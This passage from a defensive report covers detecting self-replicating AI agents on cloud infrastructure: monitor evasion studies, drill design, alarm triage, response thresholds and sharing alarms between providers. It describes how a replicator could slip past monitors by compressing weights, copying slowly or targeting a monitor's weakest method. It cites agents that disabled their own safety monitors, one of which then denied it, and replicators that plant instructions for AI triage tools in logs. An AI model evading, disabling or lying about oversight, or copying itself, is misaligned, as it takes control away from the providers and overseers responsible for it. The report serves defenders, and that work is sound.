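The study tested only one attack on one program with one detector, and it checked the variant against the detector's records without running it as a live attack. The paper says this establishes that the risk exists but not how large it is. It also assumes that the attacker knows how the detector works, because the workings of any popular product leak out. That assumption seems sensible for AI replicators too, since a model's training data may include the monitor's documentation.

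*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) tested two classifiers that judge Android apps by their code rather than their behaviour. Of 5,952 malicious apps, the ordinary classifier caught 5,330 (90%), and a version hardened against evasion caught 4,108 (69%). The researchers then modified the apps that each classifier had caught. Every app they managed to modify escaped detection, although the hardened classifier forced them to make more changes. This was a worst case, because the attacker knew everything about the classifier.

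Behavioural classifiers are closer to an infrastructure monitor. In *Tarallo*, Digregorio and colleagues (2025) modified only malware that the classifier had already caught, so detection started at 100%. After the changes, 57% to 99% of runs escaped a classifier the researchers had studied, depending on the test conditions, and 47% to 63% escaped one they had not studied. Keeping a monitor's workings secret therefore probably helps a little, but not enough to rely on.

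Two details make these results less bleak for defenders. Evasion worked in 97% to 99% of cases when the researchers only edited recorded behaviour, but usually less often when they ran the programs, because the same program behaves differently from one run to the next. A replicator on an unfamiliar machine would have the same difficulty. The second classifier also could not reliably recognise the original malware at its recommended false alarm rate of 0.1%, so the researchers raised the rate to between 10% and 32.5%. No cloud provider could run a monitor with so many false alarms, so the experiment is poor evidence about monitors that would be practical to use.

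In *Whetstones*, Luo (2026) let malware and the defences against it adapt in turn. The malware first completed its tasks undetected by four security products running at once. Luo's behavioural detector then caught it 93% of the time, with a false alarm rate of 3.84%. After several more rounds, a new variant survived all three of its runs undetected. Luo built both the malware and the detector in a small laboratory, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The 93% rate was accurate for the malware Luo measured it on, but it did not predict that a later variant would escape detection.

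### Training a detector on examples of evasion

Designers can harden a detector by training it on examples of evasion. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, did this with a detector of Windows malware that its operators update regularly. Before hardening, one kind of evasion succeeded 100% of the time and another 13%. Hardening cut these rates to as little as 3.2% and 5.1%. (The 100% exaggerates the practical danger, because the changes in that test did not have to leave a working program.)

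However, hardening against one kind of evasion did not protect against the other. More thorough hardening reduced the second kind of evasion from 5.1% to 3.2%, but it also lowered malware detection accuracy by 32% to 44%.

Training against a wider range of attacks seems to help. *REPLICANT* (2026) hardened Android app classifiers against varied attacks over 15 rounds, after which two kinds of evasion succeeded on average 9.9% and 16.3% of the time. The paper attributes the broader protection to the range of attacks covered in training. In *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026), an ordinary classifier's detection rate fell from 99.8% to 87% under heavy random disturbance of the data, while a hardened classifier still detected 99.6%. Random disturbance is a milder test than an opponent who chooses each change, so the 99.6% figure probably overstates how well the hardened classifier would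 do against such an opponent.

All three studies were about judging files. For a replication monitor, they mainly support varying the tests, because a monitor hardened against slow transfers may be no better at detecting a replicator that hides in another way.

### Accuracy lost over time and outside the laboratory

Detectors get worse even when nobody is trying to evade them, because both harmful and harmless software change. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) measured this in *TESSERACT* with 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018. They used the F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate into one number between 0 and 1. Two well-known classifiers scored 0.85 and 0.84 in the usual kind of test, where the training and test data both mix apps from all years. When trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the following four years, the same classifiers scored 0.47 and 0.36.

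The usual test is too easy because malware comes in families. A classifier trained on one member of a family will probably recognise the others, including some that did not yet exist at the time it is supposed to represent. In an earlier version of the study, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) argued that this and a similar error had inflated published scores of up to 0.99.

A fair test, according to Kan and colleagues, follows three rules:

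1. All the training data are older than all the test data.
2. The harmless and harmful samples come from the same period. Otherwise the classifier may learn to tell old software from new.
3. The share of harmful samples in the test matches the share in real use.

The first two rules are easy to apply to replication. Testers should test a monitor trained on the Palisade and Toronto experiments against agents built on newer models, and they should stage mock replications in the same weeks they record the harmless traffic. Nobody can follow the third rule because the base rate is unknown, so testers should calculate precision for several base rates, as in the yearly example.

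Moving a classifier from the laboratory to real machines can reduce detection even more than the passing of time does. Kaya, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem*, examined three classifiers that caught about 95% of malware in the laboratory, at a false alarm rate of 1%, but about 17% on records from customers' computers. This was partly because other defences had already removed the easy cases, which by itself lowered detection from 95% to about 60%. Programs also behaved differently on customers' machines.

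Training on records from real computers raised detection to about 49%. Refining the method helped far less, and the best version reached 52%. A cloud provider should therefore train its monitor on its own traffic, and should expect a vendor's product developed in a test network to perform much worse than advertised.

### Common errors in evaluation

In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common errors. Every paper had at least three. Sampling bias affected 90% at least partly, and data snooping (using information that would not be available in practice) affected 73%. More than half tested only in a laboratory, which Sommer and Paxson also criticized, and more than half did not properly consider attacks on the detector itself.

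Each of the ten could easily occur in a test of a replication monitor:

| Error | How it could occur |
|---|---|
| Sampling bias | All the harmless traffic comes from one customer or one quiet week |
| Inaccurate labels | Testers count every alarm that nobody investigated as false |
| Data snooping | Designers train the monitor on traffic from after the test period |
| Spurious correlations | The monitor learns to recognise the testers' account |
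| Biased choice of settings | Designers choose the threshold after seeing the test results |
| Missing baseline | Nobody checks whether a simple limit on bytes works as well |
| Unsuitable measures | The vendor reports only accuracy |
| Base-rate fallacy | A buyer considers a 1% false alarm rate low |
| Laboratory testing only | Nobody runs the monitor on live traffic |
| Unsuitable threat model | Testers assume that the replicator knows nothing about the monitor |

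Spurious correlations are particularly hard to notice. In one experiment by Arp and colleagues, most of the harmless Android apps came from Google's store and the malware came from Chinese stores. The address of Google's store became one of the classifier's five strongest signs that an app was harmless. When the researchers took both kinds of app from Google's store, the detection rate fell from 96% to 85%, while accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%. If testers launch every mock replication from the same few machines, a monitor may likewise end up flagging those machines rather than replication.

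### Traces that a replicator can reduce but not remove

Defenders can reasonably reply that although malware can easily change its appearance, a replicator with its own weights has to move a large file and run a large computation. It can reduce these traces only by giving up speed, money or model quality. Luo similarly argues that each way of escaping a detector has a measurable drawback.

| Trace | How a replicator could reduce it | What it gives up |
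|---|---|---|
| Total data arriving on the new machine | Compress the weights or use a smaller model | Some quality, or much of its ability |
| Data transferred per day | Copy more slowly | Time, in direct proportion |
| Memory that the weights occupy | Compress them or use a smaller model | The same as for total data |
| Calculations per token | Use a smaller model | Ability |
| Average GPU load | Run the model less | Work done, and so the speed of further copying |
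| The bill for the machine | Rent a cheaper one, or break into one | Speed, or the effort and risk of a break-in |

Other traces are very easy to change, including file names, port numbers and the choice of copying program. An agent that downloads open weights afresh can also avoid the outgoing transfer of weights. The lightest replicators have no weights to move, so most of the table does not apply to them.

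Small changes to a program are sometimes enough to evade detection. Digregorio and colleagues found that 60% to 99% of runs escaped the classifier they had studied, even when the changes could add no more than 5% to the program's recorded activity. But that classifier judged the sequence of a program's actions, which is easy to alter. A replicator has no equally easy way to run a model without most of its weights.

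The greater difficulty is that a trace may look ordinary even if the replicator can't remove it. In the earlier example of a developer's cluster, compressing the weights to a quarter of their size would shorten an undetected copy from 1,000 days to 250, which still leaves the developer plenty of time. On a public cloud, the same compression would shrink the 27-billion-parameter model that copied itself in the Palisade experiments to about 14 gigabytes, with a small loss of quality. Sending that over a day takes 1.3 megabits per second, less than many video streams, so the provider would have nothing unusual to detect.

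So the reply is sound for secret weights in a quiet cluster, but weak for small open-weight models among millions of customers. A designer should base the main rules on traces that are hard for a replicator to reduce, such as the total data sent out over a month. Traces that are easy to reduce are still worth recording, because many replicators may be as careless about them as the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

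### A drill with harmless mock replications

The detection rate has to come from drills, in which testers imitate a replicator on the real network. A drill could follow these steps:

1. **Run the monitor silently.** For several weeks it records alarms on live traffic but triggers no action. This gives the false alarm rate, within the 3/*n* bound described earlier. Somebody should still read the most serious alarms in case one is real.
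2. **Build a mock replication that cannot spread.** A script copies a file of random data as large as a model, starts an ordinary inference server with a public model and scans only machines that the testers own. It works from a fixed list of destinations and deletes everything after a set time. No step requires an agent that is able to replicate.
3. **Give each mock replication a harmless twin.** Wang and colleagues did this for agent incidents, pairing each rebuilt incident with a copy that lacked only the suspected cause. Models did the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the cause present and in at most 1% without it. Here the twin would be an approved deployment of the same size. A monitor that flags both has only noticed a large transfer.
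4. **Vary the speed, size, method, starting point and time.** Some drills should take an hour and others a month, and some should start on a Saturday, when fewer people are at work. Real incidents are a good source of variations. OpenAI reports that improving its models on tests built from observed failures led to safer behaviour in deployment.
5. **Do not warn the operators.** People who expect a drill read alarms more carefully. One or two senior people must know, so that they can stop the drill before anyone suspends a real customer or calls the police.
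6. **Count a detection only if somebody responds correctly.** A test that counted alarms would have scored OpenAI's alarm of 27 June as a success, although the company failed to act on it, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported. Testers should also record how many mock copies were running when somebody stepped in.
7. **Let the testers adapt.** After the first round, a separate team learns the monitor's rules and results and tries again. The report should give the detection rates from before and after.
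8. **Repeat the drills after each change,** whether to the monitor, to the network or to the software that customers commonly run.

The last step conflicts with the fifth, because staff cannot respond to dozens of surprise drills every time an engineer edits a rule. After every change, the provider could run automated drills overnight that check only whether the alarm goes off and send the alarms to the testers. It could run full drills that also test the staff once or twice a month.

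As with Hopper, testers have to convert the detection rate and the false alarm rate to the same unit before using Bayes' rule, because one drill may span many accounts and days.

### How many drills a claim requires

Suppose a provider wants to claim a detection rate above 90%. If the true rate is *d* and the drills are independent, the chance that the monitor detects all *n* mock replications is *d*ⁿ. A monitor with a true rate of exactly 90% would pass 28 drills in a row with a probability of 0.9²⁸, or 5.2%, and 29 in a row with a probability of 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%. A weaker monitor would do so even less often. So 29 detections in 29 drills are the fewest that support the claim with 95% confidence. A single miss raises the requirement to 46 drills:

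| Detection rate claimed | Drills needed with no misses | Drills needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | 5 | 8 |
| Above 80% | 14 | 22 |
| Above 90% | 29 | 46 |
| Above 95% | 59 | 93 |
| Above 99% | 299 | 473 |

The provider has to set the number of drills in advance. If it continues until the results look good, the 95% confidence level no longer holds. Even a good monitor will sometimes fail the test, since one that detects 98% of mock replications has only a 56% chance of catching all 29. Wang and colleagues use a slightly stricter formula, under which 30 sessions without harm put the upper bound on the harm rate at about 11%. Under that formula, the claim of 90% detection requires 35 drills without a miss.

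The weak point is again that test runs may not be independent. If testers run the same script 29 times in one afternoon, the monitor will probably catch it every time or never, so they will learn little more than they would from one run. The operators will also suspect a test after the first few alarms.

Even 29 independent drills support the claim only for the behaviours the testers tried, in the proportions they tried them. If they used five copying methods about equally often, each method got roughly six drills, and detecting all six supports a claim of only about 60% for that method. If the monitor always catches four methods and catches the fifth half the time, its average detection rate across the five is 90%, but a replicator that has learned this will use the fifth. The provider should therefore report the result for the worst method. Supporting a claim of 90% this way takes 29 drills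 for each of the five methods, or 145 in all.

Running more drills doesn't show whether a monitor would catch a sixth method that nobody thought of. A network version of Luo's detector caught all 85 attacks in its test, which by the same formula supports a detection rate above 96% for attacks of those kinds. Luo's original detector also did well at first, but then it completely missed one variant.

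### Keeping the monitor out of the agent's reach

A detection rate from drills also applies only while the monitor is switched on. If a replicator could disable it in one case in five, a rate of 95% would fall to 76%. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that two of its agents had disabled or weakened safety monitoring during internal coding jobs, and that one then denied it (The Korea Times, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*, 2026). An agent can do this without trying to hide anything, because a monitor that slows down a job or fills a log with errors can look like a fault to repair.

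The monitor should therefore run where the agent has no permissions, which for a cloud provider means the hypervisor or the network equipment. Its records should go to storage that accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone change old ones. Changes to the monitor's rules should need a second person's approval, as with registered transfers. The agent also shouldn't be able to read the thresholds or test its behaviour against the monitor repeatedly, since it could then learn which behaviour goes unflagged.

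Some sensors have to run on the monitored machines, for example to list which programs are running. Each should send a regular signal so that staff can notice when it stops. But sensors also fail for ordinary reasons, and if each of 10,000 servers loses its sensor once a year, about 27 will go silent every day and staff will soon ignore them. A better rule would be to raise an alarm only when a sensor goes silent and the network equipment records an unusual transfer from the same machine within a few hours. In the drills, testers can switch off a sensor without warning and time how long staff take to ask why.

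## Investigating alarms and limiting the harm of mistaken shutdowns

In the yearly example, the monitor raises about ten false alarms a day. If each takes an analyst 30 minutes, one person can handle the five hours of work. If the alarms come at random, though, about one day in 12 will bring 15 or more. Somebody also has to be on duty at night and at weekends, because a replicator can finish a copy long before the morning shift starts. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes about five full-time staff, although the alarms fill only 35 of the week's 168 hours. A large cloud provider presumably has such a team already and would add these alarms to its queue.

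Staying alert is harder, because only about one alarm in 400 is true. The true alarms all come from the same event, so an analyst could work for most of a year without seeing one.

### What analysts say about their alarms

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21 at seven security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's alarms. Of the 20 surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools frequently raised false alarms, and 18 agreed that a human had to take part in the first analysis. The 99% in the title is one lead analyst's estimate of the share of false alarms, and the analyst said that the team still had to look at them. The sample was small and not random, and five of the seven centres were in Britain.

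Interviewees said that many "false" alarms were what one of them called benign triggers, meaning that the detector had correctly identified the activity but the activity had a legitimate reason. One team investigated a flood of unusual network traffic and eventually learned that somebody had installed a new security tool without telling them. Most false alarms from a replication monitor would probably be of this kind, since a large transfer would in fact have taken place and a model would have started. A record of who approved the transfer would remove these alarms, but a more accurate sensor would not.

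In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts from an American supercomputing centre between 2018 and 2022. Benign triggers made up 49% of the alerts and failed attacks at least 27%, while only 0.01% were related to successful attacks. The centre's nine-person security team received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and from 2020 software handled some of them by blocking the addresses involved. The network alerts still missed four of the 11 successful attacks in the period.

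The 0.01% is a share of alerts and amounts to roughly 11,600 alerts from at most seven attacks. A single break-in in November 2021 set off about 1,100, nearly all of them for one burst of login attempts. Comparing monitors by their share of true alerts therefore favours the one that raises the most repeat alerts for the same attack.

Not everyone agrees that false alarms are a serious problem. In a 2019 interview study, Kokulu and colleagues found that security staff did not much mind them, which led Alahmadi and colleagues to investigate. Benign triggers may explain part of the disagreement, because an analyst who recognises the cause can dismiss the alarm quickly and may not consider it an error.

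Recent surveys suggest that false alarms are a growing burden on security teams. *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025) reports that 73% of respondents named false positives as a main challenge, up from 64% a year earlier. SANS trains security staff and doesn't sell detectors, but the survey's sponsor, Rapid7, does. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) cites another SANS survey in which two-thirds of teams could not keep pace with their alerts, and adds that nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated in many organisations. A replication alarm in such a queue may never reach an analyst, even if the monitor rarely raises false alarms.

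### Why people miss rare targets

When true alarms are rare, even an analyst with plenty of time may overlook one. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search simulated baggage X-rays for tools such as hammers and wrenches. When the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose about fourfold. Trained radiologists and airport security officers show the same effect, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. In a computer security study, people who processed 300 simulated office emails were significantly more likely to fall for an attack when attacks made up 1% of messages than when they made up 5% or 20%.

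The effect gets much stronger when targets appear less than 1% of the time. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes an analysis of about 200 million searches by players of a phone game about airport scanning. Players found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If a monitor has 0.25% precision, the share of its alarms that are real falls between those two frequencies.

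These percentages probably don't carry over to alarms, because an analyst can spend half an hour with an account's records, while a player glances at a picture for a few seconds. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that many misses happen because people get used to answering "nothing there" too quickly, and that misses fall when they can correct their last answer. A provider can therefore let analysts reopen an alarm they have just closed, and avoid judging them on how many they close in a day. More time may not help with inattention, the other likely cause. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most misses to it in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, based on an experiment with 60 people.

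Another remedy is to make true alarms less rare by adding artificial ones. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of 250 displays. When the researchers added 50 displays that all contained a T, and told the students afterwards where it was, the students found more of the other Ts and raised hardly any more false alarms. Many countries require airports to do something similar, using software that adds fake weapons to the images of real bags.

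A provider could do this with recordings from its mock replications. Adding one artificial alarm a day to ten false ones would raise the share of alarms that deserve a "yes" from 0.25% to about 9% and add half an hour of work. The artificial alarms would have to vary, because the students improved mainly on targets that resembled the added ones. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* also found that inserting test cases was no better than having two people read every image, but having a second person review every alarm would double the workload.

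### Sorting alarms with AI

Software can also reduce the number of alarms that people have to read. Even before security teams had AI agents, machine learning did this well in favourable conditions. Roelofs and colleagues (2024) tested a model that combined weak signals from many alerts at a company with more than 50,000 employees. It identified all 592 attacks and wrongly flagged only two other cases. There is no comparable set of real AI replication cases on which to train or test such a model.

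AI agents don't need one, because they can investigate a case they have never seen before. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 23 language models the disks of ten cloud machines that the researchers had broken into, along with the alerts from a security product. Each model had to reconstruct the attack and write a plan for cleaning the machine. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, earned 72.4% of the available credit, and no model found and fixed everything on any machine. Models did well on problems that had set off an alert but worse on those that hadn't. On average they found 75% of what the test classed as intrusion items, such as malicious programs, and 59% of the methods the attacker had set up to keep access. When the intruder is a self-replicating AI, missing the second kind is worse, because those methods can let a copy restart after the cleaning.

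More capable models have come out since, so these scores probably understate what current models can do. The bigger limitation for alarm sorting is that an intruder had been on all ten machines, so a model that called every machine compromised would have been right each time. The test therefore can't measure the false alarm rate, which a provider with 3,650 false alarms a year most needs to know.

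Human analysts also make mistakes when judging alarms. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 analysts at one European security operations centre six sets of real alarms from their own network. The analysts judged 83% of them correctly, but only 39% of their explanations named the actual cause. Neither experience nor confidence predicted who would explain well. The study deliberately included some ambiguous cases, so the error rate on an ordinary day may be lower.

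Many teams use AI without having decided what it may do. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports that 79% of the 444 practitioners surveyed used AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% had built them into a defined workflow. Crowley warns of "confident, well-formatted output that no one has the expertise to challenge".

A sensible arrangement for replication alarms would let the AI gather the evidence, rank the alarms and close only those with a documented harmless cause, such as a registered transfer. People would review a random sample of the closed alarms, and testers would slip mock replications into the queue and count how many the AI wrongly closes. The AI should work mainly from the provider's own records, because a replicator could plant instructions for it in the logs of a machine it controls.

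Removing false alarms should make people better at recognising true ones, because true ones become a larger share of what they see. A tool that silently blocks most attacks has the opposite effect, because it makes the remaining attacks even rarer.

### How much time a provider has

*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that intruders went unnoticed for a median of 14 days in the cases that the security company Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 11 days the year before and from the 10 days that Air and colleagues used for comparison. For espionage the median was 122 days, and a replicator that hides might be closer to that. Organisations discovered the intrusion themselves in only 52% of cases.

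At 30 to 60 minutes per copy, a chain like Palisade's could in theory make 336 to 672 successive jumps in 14 days, though it would almost certainly run out of suitable machines first. At the Toronto worm's slower pace, 14 days would be enough for about 42 copies.

The median covers the time before anybody noticed, which only a better monitor can shorten. Automatic action shortens the delay after an alarm, which is already much smaller. In Lemon's survey, 43% of respondents said their organisation typically contained a confirmed threat within seconds or minutes, 38% said hours and 13% said a day or more. These are respondents' own estimates, and they cover only the time after someone has recognised the threat as real.

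Even a delay of a few hours matters, because if every copy made another each hour, one copy would become 16 in four hours. A provider can't rely on a person to act before the next copy is made, at least on a Saturday night, so some first step has to be automatic.

Security teams are reluctant to allow this. Only 13% of Lemon's respondents had fully automated responses, down from 16% a year earlier, and Lemon suspects the reason is caution about false positives and disruption. Alahmadi and colleagues cite the 2013 breach of the American retailer Target as an example of what such caution can lead to. Target's new detection system found the hackers' malware and raised an alarm, which staff in Bangalore passed on to Minneapolis, where nobody acted. The system could have deleted the malware by itself, but Target's security staff had switched that function off.

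### When protective software does the damage

Target's staff had a recent reason for caution. On 21 April 2010, the antivirus company McAfee released an update that misidentified svchost.exe, an essential part of Windows, as a virus. On many computers running Windows XP Service Pack 3, the software quarantined the file, and the machines restarted repeatedly or lost their network connection. McAfee withdrew the update within hours, but computers without a network connection could not download the correction, so technicians had to repair them one at a time. The affected organizations included hospitals, police and supermarkets.

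The failure of 19 July 2024 was much larger. The security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a configuration file that required its Windows software to read 21 input values, when the software provided only 20. The software crashed when it tried to read the missing value, and because it ran in the kernel, the innermost part of the operating system, Windows crashed too. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then, Microsoft estimated, 8.5 million computers had crashed. Airlines, hospitals and banks lost systems they depended on, and staff again had to fix many of the machines by hand.

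Of these two cases, only McAfee's was a false alarm. Its software classified a harmless file as harmful and acted on that classification. CrowdStrike's failure came from a faulty update, not from classifying anything on customers' machines, so a low false alarm rate gives no protection against this kind of failure. Protection comes from testing each update, sending it to a few machines first and being able to withdraw it from machines that no longer start.

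McAfee's case also shows that an average false-positive rate is a poor measure of the harm false alarms can do. Its update misjudged one file, which would count as a single error in a laboratory test of a million files. But within hours, the software quarantined that file on a great many customers' computers, which depended on it. A provider's monitor could fail in the same way if a popular model library changed how it delivers files and thousands of customers suddenly matched the pattern for replication.

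A limit on the number of automatic actions would contain such an error. With ten false alarms a day, the monitor should rarely flag 20 customers for isolation within one hour. If it does, either a rule is faulty or a replicator is spreading quickly, and a person has to find out which. In the meantime, the monitor could keep slowing suspicious traffic but stop taking machines offline. The limit would also give a real replicator more time to spread, so the provider needs someone on call who can lift it within minutes.

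### Choosing a response by its cost

A provider has many options between ignoring an alarm and closing an account. The costs in this table are invented, and the thresholds follow from a rule explained below.

| Response | What a replicator can still do | What happens to an innocent customer | Cost of a mistake | Smallest probability that justifies it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record the alarm | Everything | Nothing | Almost nothing | None |
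| Check the records and ask the customer | Everything, until somebody answers | A phone call | $50 | 1 in 1 million |
| Slow traffic to unfamiliar addresses | Run, and send small files | A late backup | $500 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Isolate the machine and preserve its state | Run, but without a network | One service goes down, no data are lost | $20,000 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Suspend the account | Nothing on that account | All services go down | $50,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

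Preserving a machine's state means keeping its disks and the contents of its memory. Switching the machine off erases the memory, which may hold the agent's latest instructions or the address of the next copy. An innocent customer can also resume their work from the saved state.

The supercomputing centre that Yang and colleagues studied responded in stages to a break-in in November 2021. Analysts first blocked all traffic to and from the affected server. They then suspended related servers and closed the database port that the attacker had used. In late December they restored an image of the server for investigation and shut it down. This order also makes sense for a replicator, because cutting the network prevents further copies and leaves time for the other steps.

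The choice of whether to act on an alarm depends on the probability *p* that the alarm is true, the benefit *B* of acting if it is, and the harm *C* of acting if it isn't.

1. Acting brings an expected benefit of *p* × *B*.
2. It brings an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*.
3. The benefit is larger when *p* is greater than *C* / (*B* + *C*).

If wrongly suspending a customer costs $50,000 and stopping a replicator prevents $50 million of harm, the threshold is 50,000 / 50,050,000, or about 0.1%. The monitor's precision of 0.25% is above that threshold, so the rule seems to support suspending every account that triggers an alarm.

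That would be a mistake, because the nine true alarms come from one event and the provider can prevent its harm only once. The right comparison is one event among 3,650 false alarms, or 0.027%, which is well below the threshold. Automatic suspension would cost $182.5 million a year in mistakes to prevent $50 million of harm. (If several false alarms concern the same customer, the provider should count those once as well.)

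Checking all 3,650 false alarms at $50 each costs about $180,000 a year, so the checks pay for themselves even if they stop the replicator only one time in 100. They would probably be worthwhile even if replication happened once a century, since checking a century's false alarms would cost about $18 million. If there were 100 events a year, even automatic suspension would be justified. Checking every alarm therefore makes sense at any plausible base rate, but whether to suspend automatically depends on the actual rate, which is unknown.

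Whether to suspend a customer after the check depends on how accurate the check is. If it works as well as the independent second check described earlier, about 37 false alarms a year remain, and the probability that a confirmed case is real rises to about 2.4%. The rule then supports suspension, although nearly all the suspended customers would be innocent. If the check confirms half the false alarms, suspending those 1,825 customers would cost $91 million and could not be justified.

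The provider shouldn't follow the formula and suspend 37 innocent customers a year, because the formula leaves out milder options. *B* should include only the harm that a response prevents beyond what the next milder one would. If isolating the machine already prevents nearly all the harm, suspending the whole account adds little, and the threshold for suspension rises steeply. *B* also shrinks when other copies are running elsewhere, since closing one account no longer stops the replicator. *C* varies enormously between customers. For a hospital whose patient records are on the server, it could easily reach $50 million, which would raise the threshold to 50%.

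Slowing the traffic is the best candidate for automatic action. Doing so after every false alarm would cost $1.8 million a year, which is worthwhile if it raises the chance of stopping the replicator by about four percentage points. At 10 megabits per second, the 54 gigabytes of the smallest successful Palisade model take 12 hours to send, instead of seven minutes at full speed, which leaves time for someone to make the check. Slowing the traffic would not stop a replicator whose new copy downloads the weights from a public library, or one that copies only text files.

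The rule also assumes that the provider decides only once about each alarm. In simulations, *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* found that policies with a waiting time did better than a "Bayes policy", which presumably resembles this rule. A provider can get some of that advantage by recalculating *p* whenever new evidence arrives, and slowing the traffic in the meantime makes the wait safer.

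### Asking, notifying and hearing appeals

The provider should first check with the customer, who is most likely to know the answer. An agent that has taken over an account can read its messages and reply that everything is fine, so the provider should call a phone number that can't be changed with the account's everyday login. The provider should ask a question that requires some knowledge, such as who started the transfer and why, because a busy customer may just say yes to "Is this you?" The customer may also make an honest mistake, as the ROME team did when it first took its own agent's activity for an outside break-in or a configuration error.

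Customers with critical services could register them in advance, with a contact who answers at any hour. The provider would then promise to call before isolating those machines. It shouldn't promise to wait indefinitely for an answer, or these accounts would become the most attractive to steal.

If the provider isolates a machine, it should tell the customer at that moment, because an agent that read an advance warning could use the time to copy itself. The notice should list what the monitor recorded, for example that the server received 54 gigabytes at 14:05 from an address it had never contacted and then scanned 3,000 others. It should leave out theories about the cause, which are harder for a customer to check than a time and an address. Moosmann and colleagues' analysts could usually tell whether an alarm was real, but their explanations of the cause were usually wrong or imprecise.

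Someone who did not make the original decision should review each appeal, within hours if a business is offline. The reviewer can restore service in steps, for example by reconnecting the machine to known addresses first. An AI can also write a good appeal, so the reviewer has to confirm who sent it. The provider should also record the outcome of each appeal, because successful appeals are among the few reliable ways to identify false alarms. These records will miss any customer who moves to a competitor without complaining.

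The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, already requires part of this. Hosting companies, including cloud providers, must give reasons when they suspend a customer for illegal content or content that breaks their terms. They must also say whether they used automated means and how the customer can contest the decision. These duties may not apply to suspensions for suspicious traffic, because it is debatable whether a traffic pattern counts as content. Ordinary cloud hosts also don't have to run an internal complaints system, which the Act requires only of online platforms such as social networks and marketplaces. In the United States, a provider's duties depend mostly on its contract with the customer, and cloud contracts commonly let the provider suspend an account immediately for a security risk.

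### Sharing alarms between providers

The Palisade chain crossed three companies, and each would have seen only its own part. Suppose the first provider has an alarm about a large outgoing transfer, with odds of 1 to 3,650 that it is a real event. It asks the receiving provider whether the new machine soon scanned other addresses and sent out a transfer of similar size. If 90% of replicators' new machines do this but only 1% of innocent customers' machines do, a "yes" improves the odds to about 1 to 41, far beyond the threshold for isolating both machines. The answer adds as much evidence as a good second detector would, and it is more independent than most because it comes from another company's records.

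Few organisations routinely exchange information, even when it is less sensitive. In Lemon's survey, 37% shared detection rules or indicators, such as suspicious addresses, with outsiders, while 50% did not. Exchanges with government agencies and vendors were mostly ad hoc. A company that waited until an emergency to find the right person at another company would lose much of the time gained by slowing the traffic.

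Providers should be careful about sharing unconfirmed alarms as a list of suspects. Nearly all the customers on such a list would be innocent, and if other companies acted on it automatically, one provider's mistake could take a business offline everywhere. Two companies that copy the same entry would also appear to confirm each other. Each shared alarm should therefore include the evidence, the name of the company that first observed it, whether anyone has confirmed it, and an expiry date. Confirmed cases are worth sharing at once, along with the login keys, scripts and network addresses the replicator used, so other providers can search their older records for related copies.

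Those records may not go back far enough. Kutscher warns that many organisations delete logs after 90 days, although some intruders stay for nearly 400. A provider might already have deleted the relevant logs by the time it receives a report about a replicator that has been running for months.

The law permits most of this sharing but requires little of it. Under the EU's NIS2 directive, cloud and data-centre companies must send national authorities a first warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident and a fuller notification within 72 hours. Sharing with other companies is voluntary. In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits over sharing threat information. It lapsed in autumn 2025, and Congress then revived it only for short periods, so providers need to check that it is in force before relying on it.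 Neither law was written for replicating AI, and an isolated alarm about one customer's server would probably not count as a significant incident under NIS2. Providers that want to ask each other quick questions about suspicious transfers will have to agree on contacts, formats and privacy limits themselves.
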